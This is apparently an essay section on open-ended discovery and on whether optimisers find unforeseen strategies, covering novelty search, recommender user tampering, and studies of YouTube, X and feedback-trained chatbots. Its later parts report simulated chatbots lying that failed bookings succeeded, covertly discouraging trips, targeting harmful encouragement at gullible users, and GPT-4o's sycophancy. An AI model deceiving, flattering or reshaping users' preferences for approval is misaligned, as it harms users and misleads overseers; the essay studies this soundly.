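Stanley and Lehman conclude in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that "almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind". They call these prerequisites stepping stones, and FoAM's reading notes on the book quote many of their examples. Engineers built the first computers with vacuum tubes, but nobody developed vacuum tubes in order to compute. If an inventor in 1850 had scored every new device by how well it computed, early vacuum tubes would have scored zero. The first engine was not invented for aeroplanes.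 Microwave ovens came from radar equipment, after Percy Spencer noticed in 1946 that a magnetron had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket.

They support this with striking examples rather than a count of inventions, so we can't tell how widely it holds. They also accept that objectives work well when the goal is modest or only one step away. Their claim is about ambitious goals, where the intermediate steps look nothing like the result.

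Lehman and Stanley (2011) had already tested the idea on a small scale. In *Abandoning Objectives*, they simulated a robot that had to get through a maze in a fixed time. A small neural network controlled the robot, using six sensors that detected nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the exit. The learning method was a form of evolution, which is not quite RL, though both use a score to decide which behaviour to encourage. The computer kept a population of 250 networks, made altered copies of those with the highest scores, and tested the copies in turn.

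The researchers compared two ways of scoring the same robots. In the goal-directed version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. But the mazes had dead ends that ran almost up to the exit, with a wall in between. A robot in one of these dead ends got a high score, but it would have to move away from the exit to make progress.

In the other version, which Lehman and Stanley call novelty search, the score ignored the exit and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new:

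ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is where the robot finished, μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest places where other robots had finished, and dist is the square of the distance between two places. If k is 3 and the nearest finishing points are 1, 2 and 2 units away, the score is (1 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3, or 3. If they are 10, 10 and 20 units away, the score is (100 + 100 + 400) ÷ 3, or 200. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, another robot that finishes there scores close to zero, and it can score well only by getting past the dead end. The program kept a record of the most novel finishing points so that the search would not keep returning to the same places.

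As a control, a third version gave out scores at random. Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on each maze:

| | Medium maze: runs solved | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Goal-directed search | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, about a third of the 56,334 needed when selecting for closeness to the exit. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness worked no better than assigning random scores. Novelty search also did better at getting a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Its robots covered 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, against 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance travelled. Many of the robots selected for distance had settled on ways of moving that got them a little further at first but could never develop into a proper walk.

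A reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else would not have misled the robots, so a defender of RL could say that the distance to the exit was a bad reward. But all the early attempts would have scored 0, which would have guided the robots no better than random scores. A reward given only for curing Alzheimer's would have the same problem.

### Raileanu on the missing signal

Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, applied Stanley and Lehman's argument to science in a 2026 talk. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports her argument that Move 37 shows what optimisation can do once somebody has supplied the objective. Go has a clean reward, but "in science the objective is not given", and deciding what counts as progress on an open question is most of the work. Someone in the 1800s who wanted a personal computer would not have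 got one by building a bigger abacus.

Raileanu, who works at Hassabis's own company, does not reject the lesson of AlphaGo. Her approach to scientific discovery starts with RL, for problems where people can measure progress. She would combine it with a search for new problems, and with training across a very wide range of research tasks so that the system gets better at discovery in general. In the search for new problems, ideas would earn credit for being novel, diverse or interesting as well as for performing well. Those qualities are hard to measure. "The key is, do you have the right signal?" Raileanu asked. As a stopgap, she suggests asking a language model what a person would find interesting, so that the system at least keeps ideas that have no use yet. The selection will only be as good as the model's judgment.

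### Novelty needs a measure too

Novelty search does without a goal, but it still has this problem because it needs a definition of "different". Lehman and Stanley write that this measure "must be fitted to the domain". In the maze, they chose the robot's finishing position, which was a good choice because the robot's task was to reach a certain place. Rewarding robots for turning their wheels in an unusual rhythm would have been useless.

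They tested how much the choice mattered. When they divided the hard maze into just 16 squares and treated all finishing points within a square as the same, the search took about three times as long but still worked far better than aiming for the exit. Recording 200 positions along the robot's route hardly changed the results. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Two robots on opposite sides of the exit could then look identical, even if one was in a dead end and the other was on the right path.

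The maze's outer walls also helped, because with them in place a robot that finished somewhere new had usually learned something about the maze. When the researchers removed two of these walls, robots could score well by wandering off into empty space in new directions, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Goal-directed search did no better, succeeding in 2.

Science has no obvious equivalent of those walls. Theories can differ from one another in endless ways, and most of these lead nowhere, like the space outside the maze. Experiments and logic rule out many theories but leave many dull ones. Lehman and Stanley saw this difficulty themselves. After novelty search finds the exit of a maze, it can continue forever, producing robots that stop in slightly different places, which nobody would find interesting. According to FoAM's notes, the book adds that on hundreds of random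 mazes, both methods began to fail as the mazes became more complicated, though novelty search solved harder ones.

Novelty search is good evidence that pursuing a goal directly can fail even when a solution is attainable. It does not show that a machine can manage without human judgement, because people decided what should count as different, and they already knew what a solution would look like.

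### How much guidance a search needs

Judges, objectives, walls and rules all guide a search. A forum writer called porby argued that this guidance, or structure, explains most of what RL has achieved, in an online discussion about whether AI would be safer without RL. Byrnes also took part in the discussion.

Porby compares two ways to train a two-legged robot to climb a mountain 15 kilometres away. In one, the robot gets no reward until it reaches the top. In the other, it gets a reward at every step, which takes account of even a slightly misplaced toe. The detailed reward makes training much easier but leaves the robot little freedom, because the designers have more or less decided how it will walk. The distant reward leaves the robot free to climb in any way, but a robot that begins with random movements will never get to the top, so it will never receive a reward to learn from.

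Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with 10 options, only one of them correct. If the reward comes only after all 20 correct choices, random guessing succeeds about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If the system learns after each step whether it chose correctly, it needs at most 200 tries. Porby therefore thinks that whenever RL seems to have done something impressive with a rare or distant reward, something else guided it, such as a good model of the world. On this view, an unguided search would take too much computation to succeed.

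In AlphaGo Zero's case, the exact simulator and the equal opponent did much of the guiding.

Byrnes thought this was true of current techniques but might change. Future systems could build their own models of the world and work out for themselves which intermediate steps to reward. Porby replied that these would be forms of guidance too. By then their views were close. Byrnes agreed that a search with no structure would fail, and that the results of a highly structured search would be largely predictable. But he saw no reason why a system could not have enough guidance to succeed while remaining free enough to surprise its designers.

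His first example was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to predict the consequences of its moves without being told the rules. Nobody could tell from its code how it would play chess, only that it would probably win. His second was human civilisation, since someone who knew everything about how the brain learns, but nothing of history, would not have predicted nuclear weapons. Porby did not dispute either example, but maintained that what matters is how much room a particular system has to explore.

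MuZero's success in chess was surprising, but every chess game still ends with an exact result. Human civilisation is a much better example of open-ended discovery, and it proves that such discovery is possible without a score. But people had a great deal of guidance from the senses and drives that evolution shaped over millions of years, and from what earlier generations taught them. Their success doesn't show that a machine could do the same with the guidance AlphaGo Zero had.

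The exchange does suggest that asking what would guide the search in each field is more useful than asking whether RL works there. In mathematics, a proof checker can provide some of the guidance. In other fields a language model might, since it has learned much of what people know about which approaches are sensible. Porby mentions this possibility, and Hassabis's plan to combine AlphaGo's search with Gemini relies on something like it. But a model trained on human writing may steer the search away from ideas that people would have dismissed, as the commentators at first dismissed Move 37.

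More freedom also allows more unintended ways to earn the reward. If porby's robot somehow learned from the distant reward alone, it might find a flaw in the physics simulator that launched it to the summit, and it would collect the full reward without climbing the mountain.

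## The view that optimisers find strategies nobody foresaw, and the evidence from recommenders

Some people think recommender systems have already found an unintended way to earn their reward, at their users' expense. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the best-known version of this claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media platforms typically train their content-selection algorithms to get as many clicks as possible. Russell thinks such an algorithm does better by changing "the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than by just learning what each user likes, because it can then predict their clicks better. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In his account the algorithms therefore learned to make users more extreme, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among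 the consequences. He suggests that a really intelligent algorithm could do much more.

If Russell is right, a fairly simple program discovered something about human psychology without most of the advantages a learning system has in Go. It had no exact simulator of its users, and nobody had told it that their preferences could change. People who expect RL to succeed outside games could cite this as a precedent, although the discovery would benefit only the platforms.

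His account combines three claims that need different evidence:

1. Incentive: a recommender can earn more reward by changing what its users want.
2. Learning: recommenders that platforms have actually used learned to do this.
3. Effect: the users of those platforms changed.

An incentive doesn't guarantee that a system will find the strategy. Users can also change even if no system has learned to change them, as people may when they watch a lot of television news.

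### How changing a user can pay

Suppose a recommender shows a user one of two items in each round. The user clicks on item A with probability 0.5, however often it appears. The user clicks on item B with probability 0.4 the first time it appears and 0.7 after that. Over ten rounds, showing only A yields an average of 5.0 clicks (10 × 0.5), while showing only B yields 6.7 (0.4 + 9 × 0.7).

A system that looks only one step ahead compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows A. It makes the same choice in every round and never gets the extra clicks. An RL system can count later clicks as well, reduced by the discount factor γ for each round of delay. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the totals are:

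A: 0.5 ÷ (1 − γ)

B: 0.4 + 0.7γ ÷ (1 − γ)

Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives 0.5 for A and 0.4 + 0.3γ for B, so B is better whenever γ is above 1/3. With B, the system gives up a tenth of a click now and gains a fifth of a click in every later round.

The calculation counts all clicks equally, regardless of why the user's behaviour changes. Item B could be a series of chess lessons, which people enjoy more once they know the rules, or a political channel that makes them angry with their opponents.

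A short-sighted system can also come to show B. Many recommenders occasionally show items at random to collect data. If the system happens to show B once, the probability that this user will click on it again rises to 0.7, and a system that detects the rise will show B from then on. The system has responded to a change in the user that it did not plan. Someone who saw only that users were watching a lot of B could not tell which kind of system had shown it.

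Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) define this idea more exactly in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They trace a path from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, and then to the reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if a system can raise its reward along this path. A system "exploits" user tampering only if, in at least one situation, it recommends something that the same training would not have led it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. In the example, having no effect means that the probability for B stays at 0.4.

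This definition separates the incentive from what a system has learned, but it is broad enough to include the short-sighted system that showed B by chance and then stuck with it. A clearer sign of strategy is when a system shows something the user is less likely to click on now because it will bring more clicks later, as a Go player sacrifices stones for a later advantage.

### Two simulations and what the researchers built into them

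Kasirzadeh and Evans found a sacrifice of this kind in a simulation. A system recommended 30 political articles in a row to one of five simulated users, choosing each article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1.

The researchers built in one way to change these users. Seeing articles from the opposing side gradually made a user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. The researchers based this on studies suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, though they stress that their version is greatly simplified.

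The system learned through Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the total future reward of each action. It was given no information about the polarisation effect, but it learned to use it. With left-wing users, it mostly recommended left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same approach with several users who were not in its training. The effect didn't work on the centrist user, and the system recommended what that user already liked.

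This was a real discovery by the system, if a small one, since it had to work out from clicks alone that annoying people would pay off later. But the researchers had put the effect there to see whether the system would find it. It also brought little advantage. A simple rule that recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a less harmful one was nearly as good. It is also a reason to doubt that a company would notice much loss if it ruled the strategy out. (The random rule showed some opposing articles too, so it probably gained a little from the same effect.)

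Russell co-wrote a second study, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by what the recommender shows them. The study used a simulation in which each user's preference is a direction, like a compass bearing, and engagement is higher when an item points the same way. All the users started near 130°.

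Carroll and colleagues built two assumptions into their simulated users that made changing those users' preferences worthwhile for a recommender. The first, which follows an economic model in which people partly choose what to want, was that users tend to move towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The second was that users behave less randomly in certain regions of preference space, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. This is essentially Russell's point about predictability.

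An RL system drove its users to one region and earned an average engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted system that looked only one step ahead. The researchers then scored the same recommendations by the preferences that users had at the start. The RL system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted system 1.99, so the RL system's users were engaged with things that their earlier selves would have found worthless. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

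The team also tried to prevent the shifts by giving the RL system extra reward for recommendations that would have suited users' original preferences, and for those that would have suited the preferences users develop when shown random items. The score by original preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. A company that cared only about engagement would not have made that change voluntarily.

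Any system that counts later engagement therefore has an incentive to change its users, provided that its choices can do so in a way that raises engagement. Both simulations also show that ordinary RL methods can find such a strategy when it raises engagement, but they don't establish how much it would do so with real people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which an RL system would act on its incentives, and that not every real setting will be like that.

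### What deployed recommenders have learned

Real effects are probably much smaller than in these examples, which makes them harder to learn. In the two-item example, the user's later probability of clicking is 0.7 for B and 0.5 for A. By usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take about a hundred showings of each item. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would take about four million showings of each. Large platforms have that much data, but the user will have seen many other items before the later clicks, and the system must work out which items caused them. A broad pattern, such as political videos leading to more political viewing, would be much easier to learn than a subtle plan for changing one person.

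*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov et al., 2026) notes that most recommenders look only one step ahead. Russell's book describes algorithms that maximise clicks, but if they predicted only the next click, they were not optimised to give up a click now to get more later.

Some platforms do use RL, and YouTube's tests are among the best documented. Chen and colleagues reported them in 2019, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes them in detail. The RL system was one of several that selected candidate videos from a catalogue of about a million, and another model then ranked the candidates. Because the RL system could not experiment freely on users, it learned from records of what earlier systems had shown them.

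Those records contained far more information about videos that the earlier systems favoured. When Chen and colleagues corrected for this, the RL system nominated nearly three times as many videos from outside the usual top ranks. Users watched 0.53% more videos, with no significant change in viewing time. A further correction accounted for YouTube showing a list of videos rather than just one. It kept the system from putting nearly all its weight on one video, so that good second and third choices could also be recommended. Viewing time rose by 0.85% and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%, so people spent about 1% longer on each video.

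The corrections explain these gains well enough without assuming any change in what users wanted. The rewards covered the next 4 to 10 hours, which is long enough to include the rest of an evening's viewing but too short to include a slow change in someone's politics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also points out that Chen and colleagues never isolated the benefit of looking ahead. They could have compared the system with an otherwise identical one that had γ set to 0. If the far-sighted version had earned more reward, they could have looked for videos it recommended despite a poor chance of an immediate click.

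Facebook's system for sending notifications comes closer to testing for an incentive. An RL system decides whether to send or drop each possible notification. Before training, Facebook's software checks whether these decisions affect anything about the user's situation that also predicts the reward. If they don't, looking ahead has no benefit and a simpler method will do. The check is similar to testing whether tampering is learnable, although the change it detects may be harmless, such as the user having already seen the news. The RL system replaced an older one for some notifications and raised activity on the site. A separate controller kept the rate of sending close to the old one, so the improvement came from choosing notifications better, not from sending more.

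A recommender can look ahead without considering the user's preferences. The Chinese shopping site Taobao used RL to promote new products, and in a one-week test in January 2021 the value of new-product sales rose by 18.03%. The system tracked each product's history of views and sales, not individual shoppers' tastes. It learned which products to promote early in their life, roughly as its designers wanted.

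Newer systems have not strengthened the case for learned manipulation. Matveev and colleagues at the Russian company VK discuss two recent recommenders, OneRec and OxygenREC, which train on their own recommendations rather than on old records. This seems closer to self-play, but the reward comes from a model that ranks items. According to Matveev and colleagues, the systems therefore learn to agree with that model and do not optimise long-term reward.

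VK's experimental music recommender looks ahead by adding up likes and listening over a session, with γ at 0.9, well above the 1/3 in the two-item example. The researchers estimated that it received more reward per session than systems trained to predict the next track. But they tested it only on recorded data, using a model to simulate listeners' reactions, so the tests could not show how it would affect real listeners.

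None of these reports describes a new strategy for changing users, or even a case of a recommender giving up an immediate gain for a later one. The evidence is weaker than in Go, where anyone could replay Move 37 and examine its effect, whereas a recommender makes enormous numbers of choices and the platform holds the records. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

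Short-sighted systems can also acquire such a strategy less directly. Companies usually test several versions of a recommender and keep the one with the most engagement. Suppose two versions both look one step ahead, but one experiments more and so shows item B to more users early on. After ten rounds it will have more clicks, and the company will keep it. The company would then be selecting for changing users, even though neither version was optimising for that. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention work by Krueger and colleagues on a similar problem, in which a training method keeps the best of a population of systems.

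In the best-documented case of an unintended strategy, video makers worked out what YouTube's algorithm rewarded, and the algorithm spread their work without having to discover anything about psychology. Habib and Nithyanand (2025) recount in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* that YouTube once ranked videos largely by clicks, which led to a rise in misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails. These became noticeably less common after YouTube switched to viewing time in 2012.

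There is no good evidence, then, that deployed recommenders learned to change users on purpose, though nobody has ruled it out for the RL systems. The claim is least plausible for the click predictors that Russell describes, unless the companies' own testing selected for this behaviour.

### Whether users changed

Researchers outside the platforms can't usually inspect the algorithms, but they can observe what the algorithms recommend. The effect of these recommendations is hard to isolate, because someone who watches extreme videos may have found them through recommendations or may have wanted them all along. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the two by comparing real viewing histories with what the same person would have watched if they had let YouTube choose.

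The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 32 were mostly centrist and 93 came from a group that watched a lot of far-right content. Only about 1% of histories fall in that group, so the researchers oversampled it.

For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one taking the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video. Since all four accounts had started with the same history, any consistent difference between them showed what the recommendations had contributed.

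The accounts that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real people had. On the researchers' scale of partisanship, where the standard deviation is 0.08, the baseline difference was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage. The difference was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos. The recommendations did not become more extreme, relative to the real person's choices, as the accounts kept watching.

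In a second experiment, accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. Within about 30 more videos, the earlier viewing had largely stopped affecting the sidebar. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. This is what one would expect from a system that follows a user's recent behaviour, and it shows no sign of a strategy to keep users at an extreme.

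These results count against the popular idea that YouTube keeps leading people to more extreme videos, at least recently. They are less informative about Russell's claim, for two reasons. First, YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, the year his book came out, and nobody outside the company can rerun the older version. YouTube said the changes cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. Second, the bots have no preferences that a video could change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the real person's later choices as showing what that person wanted, but YouTube may have influenced those wants over many years. If it had made someone more extreme in 2017, the researchers would count the result as the person's own taste.

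Habib and Nithyanand gave their automated accounts emotional preferences, so that an account with a preference for anger, for example, chose angry videos from the recommendations. YouTube then recommended more videos expressing negative emotions such as anger and grievance, and the effect grew as the accounts kept choosing them. This is compatible with the moderating effect that Hosseinmardi and colleagues found, because the accounts in that study stopped choosing videos by preference after the first 60, whereas Habib and Nithyanand's accounts continued to do so.

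A personal strategy is an unlikely explanation, because recommendations made without the account's history, and based mainly on the current video, often matched the account's emotional preference more closely than personalised ones did. A system can't carry out a long-term plan for a user whose history it isn't using. It could have learned that people who watch one angry video often watch another. The accounts' preferences were fixed here too, so the study shows that YouTube reinforces certain viewing but not that it makes people angrier.

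In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a seven-week experiment in 2023 to test whether the feed on X, formerly Twitter, changes the people who use it. They randomly assigned active American users to see posts either in the order chosen by X's algorithm or in chronological order, and surveyed them before and after. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* gives the number of participants as 4,965.

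*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* reports that switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. Users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

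Switching the algorithm off did not undo this. Science Media Centre's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that moving from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and the other researchers plausibly suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed because people kept following them.

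This may also explain an earlier result from Facebook. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* describes a large study during the 2020 US election in which turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. The participants had already been using the algorithm, so any lasting change would have happened before the study began.

The X experiment is good evidence that a feed algorithm can change what people think, and that some of the change lasts. It resembles item B, in that an early recommendation affects what the user sees and does long afterwards. But the experiment compared two whole feeds, so it can't show that engagement rose because opinions had changed. People may have found the selected posts more interesting. An algorithm could also have had the same effect without learning anything about changing users, either because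 it promoted whatever got the most reactions and conservative activists were good at getting them, or because its engineers favoured those activists' posts.

The kind of change doesn't fit Russell's account very well either. Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable effect on partisanship, and did not set out to test whether people became more predictable. A platform could test this by checking whether the users whose opinions moved most became easier to predict, and whether they clicked more as a result.

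### Chat models that learn from users' approval

Chatbots can be used to examine Russell's suggestion that a more intelligent algorithm would do more. A recommender may have only statistics about a video, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about how people think and what they like to hear. Developers can also train it on whether users approve of its answers, using feedback such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

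Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the new version.

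Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Some simulated users wanted encouragement to do things like take drugs, and the model learned to give it. Others asked the model to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

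In one version of the counselling conversations, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement while giving the others sensible advice. It did so regardless of the exact wording of the descriptions, even when they no longer said that the users were gullible.

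Attempts to prevent these behaviours had mixed results. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but more often discouraged people from making them, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed hardly any change in the trained models.

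As in the recommender simulations, the researchers decided what would be rewarded. Williams and colleagues made simulated users reward bad answers, and they admit that one of their four settings, in which users enjoyed the harmful actions the model recommended, was unrealistic. They argue that only a small minority of real users would have to behave this way for the problem to arise. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

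These models did not need to plan far ahead. Most of the conversations had only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase much, though they think this was because training became unstable. The model mostly took advantage of wishes and blind spots people already had, and usually did not have to change what they wanted. Training on approval can therefore do harm without the far-sighted strategy that Russell describes, even if a company makes its system look only one step ahead.

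Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, praising users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the training that limited flattery. The company had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. Tests with a small number of users had looked good before the release, presumably because many people liked the answers.

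For chat models, there is much better evidence that training on people's reactions produces behaviour the developers did not want. Russell's suggestion about more intelligent systems also gains some support, since the simulated chatbot could pick out the few people on whom a tactic would work. But the tactics were old. People have always flattered, lied and changed the subject, and the language model had presumably read many examples. Training in Williams and colleagues' experiment explored only by sampling answers at random from the model, so a tactic had to appear by chance at least once before the ratings could make it common.

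## Tests for judging a discovery and the inference from games

Chat models learned flattery and evasions that were effective, but hardly anyone would call them discoveries. Move 37 is a better candidate. Researchers have proposed several standards for distinguishing discoveries from behavior that is merely effective, but not all of them classify Move 37 the same way.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by how well an observer can predict what it will produce. The system produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, scientific papers or ways of playing Go. The observer studies the first t artifacts and then predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is the average loss to expect. The system is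 open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that something still more surprising always comes later, judged by what the observer knows now. Learnability means that seeing more of the earlier artifacts makes the later ones easier to predict. These invented losses fit both conditions:

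| | After seeing 10 artifacts | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in predicting artifact 40 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Loss in predicting artifact 50 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Artifact 50 is harder to predict than artifact 40 in every column, and both get easier from left to right.

Unless both conditions are required, noise could pass the test. A television showing random static is learnable, because the observer gradually learns what the static is like, but after that no picture is more surprising than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but the earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one.

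The result also depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from a series of aircraft designs, an engineering student could learn a lot, and an alien who knew everything about aircraft would find nothing new. Someone who knew perfect play would never find a Go program's strategy novel, while an average player would eventually be unable to learn from it. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want the products to be valuable to people. How long the observer watches matters too. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off.

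AlphaGo is open-ended by this definition. Its artifacts are the successive policies it produced during training, which surprised expert players and taught them to play better. But AlphaGo never had to choose its own goal, so being open-ended in this sense doesn't make it an example of the open-ended discovery people hope for in science. Hughes and colleagues themselves call AlphaGo narrow, and they think this kind of self-play cannot by itself produce science that combines ideas from distant fields.

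The definition also doesn't require the products to be true. Someone who invented ever more elaborate systems of astrology might meet it, if readers of the earlier systems could partly predict the later ones. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features are worth predicting, and they warn that an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

### Three kinds of creativity

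In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the philosopher Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are both novel and valuable. She applies this standard to single ideas, calling an idea P-creative (psychological) if it is new to whoever had it and H-creative (historical) if nobody had ever had it before.

Boden distinguishes three ways of arriving at such ideas:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump.
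- Exploratory creativity finds new things within a "conceptual space", an accepted style of thinking with its own rules, such as a theory of molecules or a style of painting.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, until Friedrich von Kekulé suggested that benzene was a ring. This opened up a whole branch of chemistry.

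Exploration is valuable in its own right. Boden thinks most historically new work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring. She also admits there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, because even a trivial rule change allows something new. Someone therefore has to judge whether the change was fundamental. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes testing for transformational creativity as an open problem that may have no solution.

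A discovery's value can be just as hard to judge at the time. Boden mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks results alone are a poor measure of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes him distinguishing intelligence, "which is a process", from skill, the output of that process. ARC Prize, a competition built around Chollet's puzzles, explains that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, which hides how well the system generalises.

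Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), his measure accounts for the range of tasks, how unfamiliar they are to the system, how much knowledge it started with and how much experience it needed. If two systems reach the same level on the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less experience is more intelligent by this measure.

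AlphaGo Zero does badly by this standard. A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, a small fraction of the program's 4.9 million. The comparison is a little unfair to the program, because Chollet's measure would also count the professional's teachers, books and general knowledge of the world, but the program still had far more practice.

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that systems with similar accuracy on them differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the puzzles may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. This objection applies more to the benchmark than to the distinction between skill and efficiency.

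An inefficient system can still make discoveries, and a cure found after ten million trials works as well as one found after ten. But efficiency matters for the inference from games because a laboratory may be able to run only ten trials.

### Hassabis's two tests

Hassabis asks for a new game as deep as Go, and also asks whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes his reason for both, that AI should be able to invent its own conjectures about science, "not just prove existing ones".

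Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* described the relativity test in more detail in February 2026. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could independently reach the theory Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that Hassabis was still proposing this test in August, although he now expected human-level AI within two or three years.

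The DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that the test should be hard. In his account, Einstein had too few observations to find the theory by looking for patterns in data, and he could not have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction, meaning the invention of an explanation, and that language models have no mechanism for this. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, discuss a similar hypothesis, the "abstraction barrier", which holds that AI trained mainly on human writing may be limited to the concepts in that writing. They consider it highly improbable that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could reason its way to relativity. The test is one way to check these predictions about language models.

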